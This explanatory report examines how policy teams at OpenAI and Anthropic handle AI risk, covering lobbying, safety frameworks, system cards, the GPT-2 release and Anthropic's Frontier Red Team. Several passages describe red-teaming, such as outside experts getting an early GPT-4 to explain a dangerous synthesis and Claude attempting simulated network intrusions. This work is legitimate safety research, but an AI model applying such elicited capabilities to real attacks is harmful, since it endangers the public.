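# Policy and government-affairs teams and the handling of AI risk inside frontier AI companies

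## What policy teams at AI companies do, and how they come to speak on risk

Policy teams at artificial intelligence (AI) companies deal with governments, study how AI affects society, and state the company's position on both. Their work matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), and Meta (the owner of Facebook). Some of the risks these companies describe are severe, such as a model helping a novice grow a dangerous virus or breaking into computer networks.

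Safety staff know the most about such risks. They are the technical employees who test models for danger, build safeguards or study alignment (the problem of getting a model to pursue what its makers intend). An official in Washington may never meet them. The information the official receives has usually gone through drafts, edits and approvals, many of them involving policy staff, who sometimes help a warning reach people the safety staff could not have reached alone and sometimes replace it with their own judgement.

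### Who does what

"Policy" is a confusing word inside these companies, because several quite different jobs go by it.

Government-affairs staff lobby, brief and negotiate with legislators, regulators and ministries. At OpenAI and Meta, they work in a global affairs department, which also manages the company's public positions. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs* gives a fair idea of the daily work: building relationships with members of the House and Senate and their aides, supporting colleagues at briefings and hearings, and preparing the company's leaders to meet officials. OpenAI asked for at least eight years of experience, credibility among Republicans in the federal government, and the ability to explain complex technical ideas to varied audiences, but it did not ask for technical training. It offered $252,000 to $280,000 plus equity.

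At OpenAI these employees ultimately report to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, through intermediate managers. For example, the state-policy post described in OpenAI's *U.S. State Policy & Partnerships Manager, Global Affairs* (2026) reports to the head of that team. Anthropic calls its equivalent department Public Policy. Its head, Sarah Heck, reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026).

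Policy research, as distinct from lobbying, is the study by company staff of AI's effects, risks and governance. Anthropic separated the two in its organisation in March 2026, when Jack Clark, a co-founder who had run policy, handed that job to Heck and took charge of a new body, the Anthropic Institute. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reported that about 30 people moved into it from three existing groups. One of these, Economic Research, tracks AI's effects on jobs, and Anthropic hired the economist Anton Korinek to lead a study there of how very powerful AI could change economic activity. Other companies divide the work differently. OpenAI's economists have worked under its global affairs chief.

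Product policy staff write and enforce the rules on how customers may use the company's products. The job described in OpenAI's *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager*, for instance, includes deciding what help ChatGPT should give a working biologist and where that help would start to assist someone planning harm. OpenAI lists Product Policy as a separate team, in San Francisco.

Safety staff work in yet another part of the company. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which deals with the most extreme threats, belongs to a technical department called Safety Systems. The team forecasts what future models will be able to do, makes sure safeguards are ready in time, and maintains the company's main safety rulebook, according to OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*. A threat modeller works out, step by step, how somebody could use a model's abilities to cause a disaster.

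Job titles are a poor guide to what policy staff do. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* advertises a safety job, although the title sounds like a lobbyist's. The team sits in Safety Systems and decides how models should handle dangerous subjects. In another advertisement for model policy work, OpenAI listed contributions to safety reports, launch reviews and the company's external communications on risk, so a member of the safety department may also write for the public. A policy team may also work on how the company governs itself. In June 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Axios he was moving to OpenAI to lead a new team, Strategic Futures. It will work on the company's positions on frontier AI policy and on its internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

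### How large the policy side has become

American law requires companies to disclose their federal lobbying but not the size of their policy departments, so the public figures are partial. The closest to a headcount is an analysis by Issue One, a political reform group, reported in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026). It found that six companies had 307 federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet, Google's parent, had 88 and Meta had 86, leaving 133 for Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in total that March, according to The Information. The Alphabet and Meta numbers cover all of those companies' lobbying, including on advertising and antitrust, so they are a limited guide to lobbying on AI risk.

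The change is clearer at the two younger companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, the first year it lobbied, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, it spent $1.56 million, up from $360,000 a year earlier, while OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million. Both were company records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

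Meta still spends several times as much. It spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). For the same quarter, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). That increase implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but The Next Web's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO evidently counts more spending than the press does, so its totals should not be combined with press figures to show a trend.

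Staff numbers have also grown. In September 2025 Anthropic was planning to double its Washington workforce, according to Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025). Six months later, Axios reported that the company was tripling its policy team and about to open a permanent office in the city.

Federal disclosures do not cover the states, where much of the legislation now is. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* reports that OpenAI has added three people to its state-level team. Jessica Schumer, who was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and is the daughter of the Senate minority leader, covers the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who came from Meta's public policy staff, covers the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan, who has more than twenty years of experience in cybersecurity and public policy, handles state cyber defence.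 Their work supports a plan Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which OpenAI, with Congress deadlocked, encourages large states to adopt similar rules until these amount to a national standard.

Some of this lobbying is directly about risk. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's federal lobbyists lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met White House officials and members of both chambers of Congress, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

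### Two documents, each with two audiences

Frontier developers publish much of what they say about danger in two kinds of document. One is the frontier safety framework, a company's rules linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework typically names a few kinds of severe harm, such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and sets a worrying level of capability for each. It describes how the company will test for that level and which safeguards must be in place once a model reaches it. It usually also names who decides.

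OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to combine capability evaluations, threat models and mitigations into a single process. Evaluations measure what a model can do. Threat models explain why that ability would be dangerous in the hands of, for example, a terrorist with a year of university biology. Mitigations are the safeguards the company uses to make that harm less likely.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report that a company publishes with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. In it, the company applies its general rules to that particular model. A reader should be able to learn which tests the company ran, how the model scored, whether it crossed a threshold, what safeguards the company put in place as a result, and what the testers were still unsure about.

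Engineers are one audience for both documents. If the framework requires a filter on dangerous answers once a model reaches a certain biology score, engineers have to build that filter, and a launch may have to wait for it.

Governments are the other, because they can copy these rules or enforce them. In April 2026, the Illinois legislature was considering two competing bills. Anthropic backed SB3261, which would require developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and would create a system for reporting catastrophic incidents, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. OpenAI backed the other bill, under which developers would not be liable for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, as Munis reported. By July, OpenAI had endorsed an Illinois approach that included compulsory outside audits, according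 to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, called the endorsement a pleasant surprise.

Once a statute requires a company to publish its safety plan and follow it, the plan's wording has legal consequences. Engineers need precise wording because vague wording doesn't tell them what to do. But precise wording also gives regulators a standard to measure the company against, so a lobbyist or lawyer who anticipates this has good reason to ask to review the draft. They may want commitments the company can keep, and they may also want commitments that require very little of it.

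The second motive is competitive. If the law copies what a company already does, the company has little to change and its rivals may have a lot. In the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration was due to decide how the government would evaluate frontier models, OpenAI and Anthropic both lobbied for competitors such as Meta to face the reviews as well, according to Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*. A policy department that hopes its company's practice will become law cares a great deal about how safety documents describe that practice. This doesn't make its interest in those documents improper, but the interest would exist even if nobody in the department had a view about biological weapons.

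### Shielding the firm or changing it

Large companies had public-affairs departments long before they had AI, and management scholars have studied them for decades. In 1982, James Post and colleagues described the department as a window through which managers look out at a changing society and society influences the company.

Meznar and Nigh (1995), in *Buffer or Bridge?*, turned the two directions into categories and tested them on 110 large American corporations. Buffering keeps outside demands from disturbing the firm's operations and tries to change the demands themselves, as when a frontier developer lobbies against compulsory audits. Bridging changes the firm to meet outside expectations, as when a developer commissions an audit because legislators keep asking for it. Meznar and Nigh found that the mix depended on how complicated and turbulent a firm's surroundings were, and on features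 of the firm such as its size and its top managers' values. Two decades later, Mellahi, Frynas, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Nonmarket Strategy Literature*, described the distinction as widely used.

The follow-up evidence is thinner than that popularity suggests. Johnson and Meznar (2005), in *Public affairs perceptions and practices*, surveyed the same firms again in 2003 and got answers from 74. They asked public-affairs officers to rate how actively their firm used six tactics, from 1 to 5. Trade associations scored highest in both 1993 and 2003 (4.01, then 4.25), and advocacy advertising scored lowest (1.75, then 1.96). Only the use of public relations campaigns grew by a statistically significant amount, from 2.31 to 2.92. In 1993, firms under more complex regulation lobbied more, but the link was weak, explaining about 5% of the differences between firms. By 2003 the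 link was no longer significant, and Johnson and Meznar suggested that lobbying may have become a generic tool that firms use whatever their circumstances.

All of these figures come from the officers' reports on their own departments. All six tactics promote the company's view to outsiders, so the comparison shows how buffering changed over ten years but shows little about bridging, which matters more for safety.

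*No news is good news?* (Meznar, Johnson and Mizzi, 2006) found that closer press coverage goes with more forceful promotion by the firm, which roughly fits the recent history of AI companies. *Bridge or buffer*, a study based on 22 interviews with communication consultants, found that bridging and buffering were both common, and linked the choice between them to a firm's size, culture, environment and strategy.

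An AI company's work can fit both categories of the scheme at once. If a company helps write a state law modelled on its own safety framework and then complies with that law, it has both changed the demand and met it. OpenAI's work in the states comes close to this. Axios credits the company with influencing the AI transparency laws of California and New York, which it must now follow.

### Strengthening and displacing

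Buffering and bridging describe how a company deals with outsiders, so two other terms, strengthening and displacing, are useful for describing how its policy staff treat its safety staff. Policy staff strengthen safety staff when they take a safety finding to decision-makers, get resources for it or make it binding, without changing its substance. They displace safety staff when they, rather than the people who know the subject best, decide what the company finds, publishes or says about risk.

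Whether a policy team buffers or bridges does not determine whether it displaces. A lobbyist can buffer by fighting a bill hard and still leave every test result exactly as the testers wrote it. A policy team can also bridge and displace at once, by adopting a test that a regulator likes but the company's own testers think is worthless.

Four questions help to tell which has happened. The first is who drafts, because the person who writes the first version chooses what it is about, and later readers mostly argue over what is already there. The second is who can change or block the draft, since a right to comment gives much less influence than a right to refuse. The third is who speaks, because an official who hears about a biology test from a lobbyist can ask a follow-up question and get a confident answer from someone who never saw the test. The fourth is whom these people report to, because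 managers settle disagreements between testers and lobbyists. If both work for an executive whose main task is to win legislative fights, the tester starts at a disadvantage.

The text alone cannot settle the matter. In a hypothetical case, a tester writes in a draft system card that the model helped untrained people through two of the five steps needed to grow a dangerous virus, and that it may help with a third, though the test was too small to be sure. A policy employee shortens this to say that the model gives untrained people meaningful help with some of the steps.

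Suppose the tester agreed to the edit because an attacker could learn from the fuller version which steps the model is good for. The full paragraph, including the doubt about the third step, still goes to the executives who decide on the release and to a government laboratory that tests models. Outside readers get a plain sentence that a legislator's aide can repeat correctly. In this case, the policy employee has strengthened the tester's work.

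Suppose instead that the tester objected and lost. The executives see only the short version, take "some of the steps" to mean less than the framework's threshold, and release the model without the stronger safeguards. Nobody outside the company learns that a third step was in question. The published sentence is the same as before, but this time the policy employee's judgment has replaced the tester's. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider would need to know what the tester thought of the change and who read the original, and companies rarely publish either.

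### What the evidence leaves out

Much of what outsiders know comes from leaks, resignations and reporting that relies on former employees. These sources reveal conflict far more often than cooperation. A researcher who quits over a suppressed finding may write a public letter about it, but reporters don't hear about it when a lobbyist passes a tester's result to a senator's staff unaltered. Even a long list of reported conflicts is therefore poor evidence of how often they happen, though it does show that they occur.

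*The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky's profile of Lehane, shows both the value and the limits of this material. Its 18 sources include former OpenAI employees, former colleagues of Lehane and lawmakers. Several of them admire Lehane, and many asked to remain anonymous. One former employee told Lapowsky that Lehane's growing influence was part of the reason some safety-minded staff left. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company values technical input and relies on it in forming its policy positions. Outsiders can't verify either statement, and both could be true.

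Lapowsky also disclosed that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has funded the publisher of Transformer, where the profile appeared. The same institute has funded Encode, whose general counsel received a subpoena from OpenAI. The reporting is still usable, but the shared funder is a reason to look for a second source where one exists.

Company material, by contrast, tends to present the work favorably. A job advertisement describes the work as the employer hopes it will go. Anthropic promises that its Institute will report candidly on what the company is learning, but outsiders can judge that promise only by what the Institute publishes. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 2026) gives the company's own account of its lobbying and accepts that a company building this technology must be clear about its positions and how it argues for them. The document appeared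 under the name of Global Affairs, the department that does the lobbying.

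## OpenAI's policy research team, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI's policy staff were judging the dangers of new models years before the company had a Preparedness team to test them. At the start of 2019, OpenAI had no safety framework and published no system cards, but its policy team helped decide whether its GPT-2 model was safe to release.

Much of what outsiders know about that decision comes from Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. Between 2019 and 2021, Shevlane did 42 interviews with people in AI research, including OpenAI staff who appear under invented names.

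### Withholding GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given a line or two, it could continue for a page in plausible English, though it often needed several tries.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company released only the smallest version, with 117 million parameters, and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

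The idea of withholding research had been around for a year. In 2018 Miles Brundage, who joined OpenAI's policy team as a research scientist around that time, was first author of a report on malicious uses of AI, written with academics and OpenAI staff. He and his co-authors asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings for security reasons, and left the question open. In its charter, published soon afterwards, OpenAI predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. One of Brundage's co-authors, by then at OpenAI, told Shevlane that it was harder to act on publication norms than to talk about them.

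A senior OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron described how the worry grew as staff tried the model and compared notes. Around December or January, Cameron used it in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted samples to colleagues on Slack, noting which ones had come out on the first attempt so that nobody would mistake a lucky result for a typical one. The samples alarmed people. This informal testing was sensible, but it had no score or threshold.

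OpenAI held GPT-2 back partly because of its abilities, but Cameron told Shevlane that the decision was also symbolic, because laboratories wouldn't be ready when it mattered if they didn't start changing their publishing habits while models were weak. OpenAI's staff also expected Google to release such models in the usual way and wanted to frame the subject first. In January, a Google team had published a post about a related system, listing the generation of realistic long articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI more or less disclosed the symbolic motive in its announcement, where it wrote that the field would eventually have to settle its publication norms, but it didn't disclose the motive involving Google.

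In May, OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters and named its approach staged release. The company would publish increasingly large versions, with time after each to see how people used it. Meanwhile, it shared the two largest with selected partners in AI and security. OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human work misuse would still require, how soon others would build something similar, and what misuse it had seen. It set no cut-offs for these factors and said it remained uncertain about some of them.

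Alec Radford, a technical researcher, was the first author listed on the February announcement, and Brundage was listed first on the May one. This change is consistent with the policy team having taken over the drafting, though the order of names is weak evidence.

The third version of GPT-2 came out in August, with 774 million parameters (OpenAI had earlier given its size as 762 million). OpenAI planned to release the largest version in a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version changed its mind. Neither did, and OpenAI released the full model in November. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a review of release methods, counts four sizes released over nine months.

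OpenAI published a report on its release strategy alongside the August version. According to MIT Technology Review, the company concluded that staged release and research partnerships had helped it understand and anticipate malicious uses, and that both were worth repeating. It also recommended that laboratories coordinate more closely over what to publish. OpenAI was assessing its own policy. Shevlane, who assessed it from outside the company, called the staged release a partial success. He estimated that it delayed the point at which a malicious actor could download a model similar to the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months.

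### The objections from machine-learning researchers

Many researchers thought OpenAI was making a fuss about an ordinary advance. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 and was therefore dangerous. The test measures perplexity, roughly how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. OpenAI did report a score of 17.48, against an earlier record of 18.3. But OpenAI was worried about how convincing a page of invented news would look to a reader, which perplexity doesn't measure. Shevlane thinks GPT-2's methods were familiar but the quality of its writing was new.

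According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, OpenAI gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration while withholding the model, and some critics wondered whether this was a publicity stunt. Shevlane explains that a laboratory in this position struggles to defend itself because calling its model dangerously capable also means claiming that it is capable, and academics already thought that industry took too much credit. According to The Next Web, press coverage immediately focused on the decision to withhold the model, and few outlets covered the research.

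A more practical complaint was that withholding the model would achieve nothing. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Shevlane put the cost of the computing at roughly $25,000 to $50,000, and a team at Google's cloud service was keen to provide the computing for free. OpenAI had conceded from the start that others could copy the model, but it was counting on them not to. Several groups did hold back their larger models until OpenAI had released its own, while others knowingly undermined the plan.

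The most damaging objection to the policy team's case was that secrecy blocked defensive research. In late May, Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but built to write fake news. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. Zellers's team also trained and published detectors to spot machine-written articles. It withheld the largest text generators from the public but gave them to researchers who asked by email. Zellers told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers who couldn't study them would have no defense when adversaries built better ones. OpenAI put limiting GPT-2's spread ahead of research access. It had published large samples of the model's output for this kind of work, but researchers couldn't use samples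 to retrain the model and see what an attacker might do with it.

The field was divided over OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The online magazine The Gradient published both an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the decision, arguing that researchers have to consider how people will misuse what they release. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the research group fast.ai, made a case for release but agreed that analysing misuse takes people from several disciplines. Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement and later ran policy at Anthropic, asked on Twitter how to assess the risk of systems whose abilities have to be tested empirically, and who should do it.

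In 2019, OpenAI's policy and technical staff handled the release of GPT-2 together. Radford and Jeffrey Wu, another technical researcher, co-wrote both the February and May announcements, so the loudest technical objections came from outside the company. GPT-2 is therefore a poor example of displacement, because there was no separate group of testers for the policy team to overrule.

### Who wrote the GPT-4 system card

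By the time OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, the work had become much larger and more formal. The company published a system card covering bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity, weapons proliferation and over-reliance (people trusting the model more than they should). The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) ends with unusually detailed credits showing who did what.

| Part of the work | Credited lead | Others credited |
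|---|---|---|
| System card | Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger | 42 people in all for the card and the analysis of broader impacts |
| Red teaming by outside experts | Lama Ahmad | More than 50 outside experts took part |
| Safety evaluations | Tyna Eloundou and Kai Xiao | 24 people in all for safety and policy evaluations |
| Economic impact and over-reliance | Pamela Mishkin | Brundage, Eloundou and three others |
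| Red teaming on non-proliferation, humanitarian law and national security | No titled lead | Sarah Shoker alone |
| Refusals and model safety | Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang | A large, mostly technical group |

The credits list roles but not departments, so the policy team's share has to be partly inferred. In his farewell post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that the teams he led had started the company's external red-teaming programme and driven its first several system cards. Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Mishkin later led a group under Brundage. Policy researchers therefore probably led the card itself, the external red teaming, and the work on economic effects and over-reliance.

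Policy and safety staff shared the work on evaluations. Xiao also worked on training GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, as did Eloundou, who appears in the economic work too. Mishkin helped with refusals, and technical staff such as Heidecke and Lilian Weng contributed to the system card. An outsider reading these credits would have trouble classifying several people as policy or safety staff.

That overlap had practical value because OpenAI could use experts' findings in training. For example, an outside chemist might get an early GPT-4 to explain how to make a dangerous compound. OpenAI collected more training data on requests of that kind. Its technical staff then had a second copy of GPT-4 grade the model's replies against a written rubric, with categories such as a clean refusal, a rambling refusal and a harmful answer. Training rewarded the replies that scored well. OpenAI reported that,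 with these and other measures, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Policy researchers organised the search for problems, and engineers used the results to change the model's behaviour. This is about as clear a case as the public record offers of a policy team strengthening a company's handling of AI risk, although almost all of the evidence comes from OpenAI.

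Agarwal, one of the card's two leads, was also the launch safety lead and so was close to the release decision. That role didn't necessarily include the power to delay the launch, and the credits don't show who could have stopped it.

OpenAI also became more secretive over these four years. In 2019, it disclosed GPT-2's size and how it had built the training data, but withheld the model. In 2023, it offered GPT-4 to the public but refused to disclose its size, training data or methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Policy staff had spent years developing the safety argument for publishing less. OpenAI now gave a commercial reason as well, and the GPT-4 report doesn't show how much each contributed to the decision.

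### Brundage's route to AGI readiness

Before joining OpenAI, Brundage earned a doctorate in the social study of science and technology from Arizona State University, held a research post at Oxford and worked for a time at the US Department of Energy. He stayed at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a research scientist on the Policy team and then as Head of Policy Research. In the second role he oversaw the red teaming, the system cards, and published research on frontier AI regulation, AI agents and compute governance (using control of computer chips to govern AI).

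Brundage's last title was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or beats people across most kinds of intellectual work, and building it safely is OpenAI's stated mission. Brundage advised the executives and the board on whether OpenAI was ready to manage increasingly powerful systems, and whether the rest of the world was ready to manage them, including by regulating OpenAI. This work was very different from testing a particular model, and it was out of public view because he was now writing for the company's leaders.

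He announced his departure in a post on 23 October 2024. Much of the coverage focused on his statement that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He treated whether they were on course to be ready in time as a separate question, and said the answer would depend on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be.

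He said he left partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. He thought a company could reasonably limit what its researchers publish, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules. But he hadn't always agreed with how the company applied them, and the constraints had become too much for him.

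Brundage's other main reason for leaving was independence. He wrote that nobody can be fully impartial about an organisation while working there every day, and that people are right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He wanted to tell governments to act faster, and had noticed that officials and others often dismiss such warnings as hype when they come from industry. People had been similarly suspicious of OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 five years earlier.

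Brundage's post also praised OpenAI. He called his position there essentially his dream job, thanked his managers for trusting him with increasing responsibility, and advised most people with the chance to work at OpenAI to take it. He credited the company with investing more in safety culture and processes, and called recent additions to its board steps in the right direction. OpenAI had offered his next venture funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, with no right to review what he published. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the money might compromise his independence or seem to. He thanked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among others, for comments on drafts, which may have influenced the favorable passages, though the final version still included his complaint about publishing.

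### Where the staff went

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The team's Economic Research group, led by Mishkin, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and later under the global affairs chief. OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other teams. Some of their projects went to Mission Alignment, a team Altman had announced about four weeks earlier. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, had worked on GPT-4's safety evaluations.

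Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards. She had joined in 2021 to help set up safety policies for businesses using OpenAI's models, then moved to Policy Research, where she worked with Brundage on dangerous-capability tests, the governance of AI agents and the possibility of AI sentience. In a message to colleagues, Futurism reported, she linked her decision to his departure and the end of the team. She wrote that some of the past year's shifts had unsettled her and that she could no longer see a place inside the company for her work. She also urged colleagues to consider that the current approach to safety might not be enough for far more powerful systems. Like Brundage, she spoke well of the past, and she thanked OpenAI for supporting unusual policy research that few others were doing.

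Campbell later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she said the team thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and worried particularly about a few companies gaining disproportionate power. Musk's lawyers called her, presumably because they expected her testimony to help their case, but her account of the team's remit fits the broad one Brundage gave before the trial.

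### Whether the work outlived the team

The reassuring interpretation is that OpenAI had outgrown the need for policy researchers to judge risk. In 2019, they did so because nobody else had the job. By August 2024, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) included a scorecard from the Preparedness Framework, under which the company could deploy only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards. That is an improvement on the list of considerations behind the GPT-2 releases, which had no cut-offs. Specialists who design tests full time will usually do it better than a policy team that also writes about chip exports. Brundage's post gives this view some support, since he thought he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI and that some policy research is better done elsewhere.

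Other observers saw Brundage's exit as a loss. Obsolete's *End of an Era* described him as one of the last of an old guard of safety and governance staff, and his exit as another sign that the old OpenAI was dead. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described it as one of a series of similar exits. NBC DFW noted that OpenAI had already disbanded its Superalignment team in May, a year after announcing it. The team had worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher credited on the GPT-4 system card, told Fortune that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left.

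The limits of a Preparedness scorecard are a stronger argument that some work went undone than the departures, which don't show this on their own. The scorecard rates one model against a set list of dangers. It doesn't assess whether the company's security is good enough, whether commercial pressure is wearing down its safety culture, or whether the company is gathering more power than anyone should have. Someone has to consider those questions together, and that was the AGI Readiness team's job. Mission Alignment was the nearest thing to a successor. OpenAI has since disbanded it and moved its seven employees to other teams, while Achiam became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

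The testing very probably moved to people better equipped for it, but it isn't clear who now assesses the company as a whole. Brundage told the executives and the board what he thought the gaps were. If the board had been ignoring him, closing the team changed little, but outsiders can't tell whether it had. Neither he nor OpenAI has published the advice, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone had to follow it.

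A dispute in March 2025 gave some idea of what an internal critic might have done. OpenAI published a post on its safety philosophy that called its handling of GPT-2 an example of "outsized caution", from a time when the company expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage replied publicly that this expectation had played no part in the decision. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution.

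Shevlane's interviews partly support each side. Cameron described the withholding as practice for stronger models, which is close to OpenAI's version. But Cameron expected fast, continuous progress, and the reasons given at the time were misuse, publishing habits and Google.

Brundage was more worried that the post treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He wrote that if he were still at OpenAI, he would be asking why the company had written the post that way. OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment.

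## Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a testing group housed in the policy department

While OpenAI was moving the testing of dangerous capabilities from its policy researchers to a technical department, Anthropic put its own testers, the Frontier Red Team, under its head of policy. The team tries to find out how Anthropic's Claude models could help someone who wants to cause harm, and what next year's models might be able to do.

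Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team, sees its purpose as protecting society from Anthropic's own products, according to *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025). An ordinary security red team attacks its own company's computers to find vulnerabilities before criminals do.

### What the team tests

Anthropic linked this work to government from the start. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) opened by citing Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and security-testing commitments announced at the White House five days earlier. In a later document, *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company wrote that a former British government official on its technical staff was leading the work and launching a new research team. The description fits Graham, who has a doctorate in machine learning from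 Oxford and spent two years advising the British prime minister on science and technology.

The team has concentrated on biology, cybersecurity and autonomy, meaning what a model can do without a person directing it. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025), a recruiting post by a team member, describes the method. Staff start from threat models, test current AI models for the abilities those threats require, and estimate when the missing abilities might appear. They also build safe demonstrations for outsiders.

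Many of the hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately insecure program to retrieve a hidden code. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that Claude went from a high-school to an undergraduate level at these within a year. On Cybench, a harder public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, compared with about 5% for the company's best model a year earlier. It could not complete an attack on a simulated network of about 50 computers by itself, but with tools that security researchers had built for the task, it could carry out an attack much like a known theft of personal data from a credit agency.

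In its autonomy experiments, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, and measured how much Claude helped staff get a robot dog to perform complicated tasks.

### Under policy, with a foot in research

In September 2025 the team had about 15 researchers and was part of the policy division, which Jack Clark then led. Anthropic's other safety and security teams worked under the company's technical leadership. Clark told Goldman that putting the team in his division was a "very intentional decision", and that its job was to produce evidence for the company's decisions and for public debate. Goldman noted that the equivalent teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were closer to technical security and research.

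In February of that year, Heaton described the team slightly differently, writing that it sat inside both the policy and the research organisations. The two accounts are compatible if Clark managed people who worked with researchers every day. The tests would have been hard to run without that contact, since the team needed models that Anthropic hadn't released.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, a 2026 job advertisement, placed the team in the Policy organisation but asked for deep security expertise and strong programming skills. It offered $320,000 to $850,000. OpenAI asked for no technical training when hiring its congressional lobbyist and offered less than $320,000. The Anthropic role did include one task similar to a lobbyist's, which was turning technical findings into "compelling demonstrations" for policymakers and the public.

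The team also had explicit instructions to publicise its findings. Graham told Goldman he knew of no other team whose job was to find these risks as fast as possible and tell the world about them.

### A biology result that delayed a release

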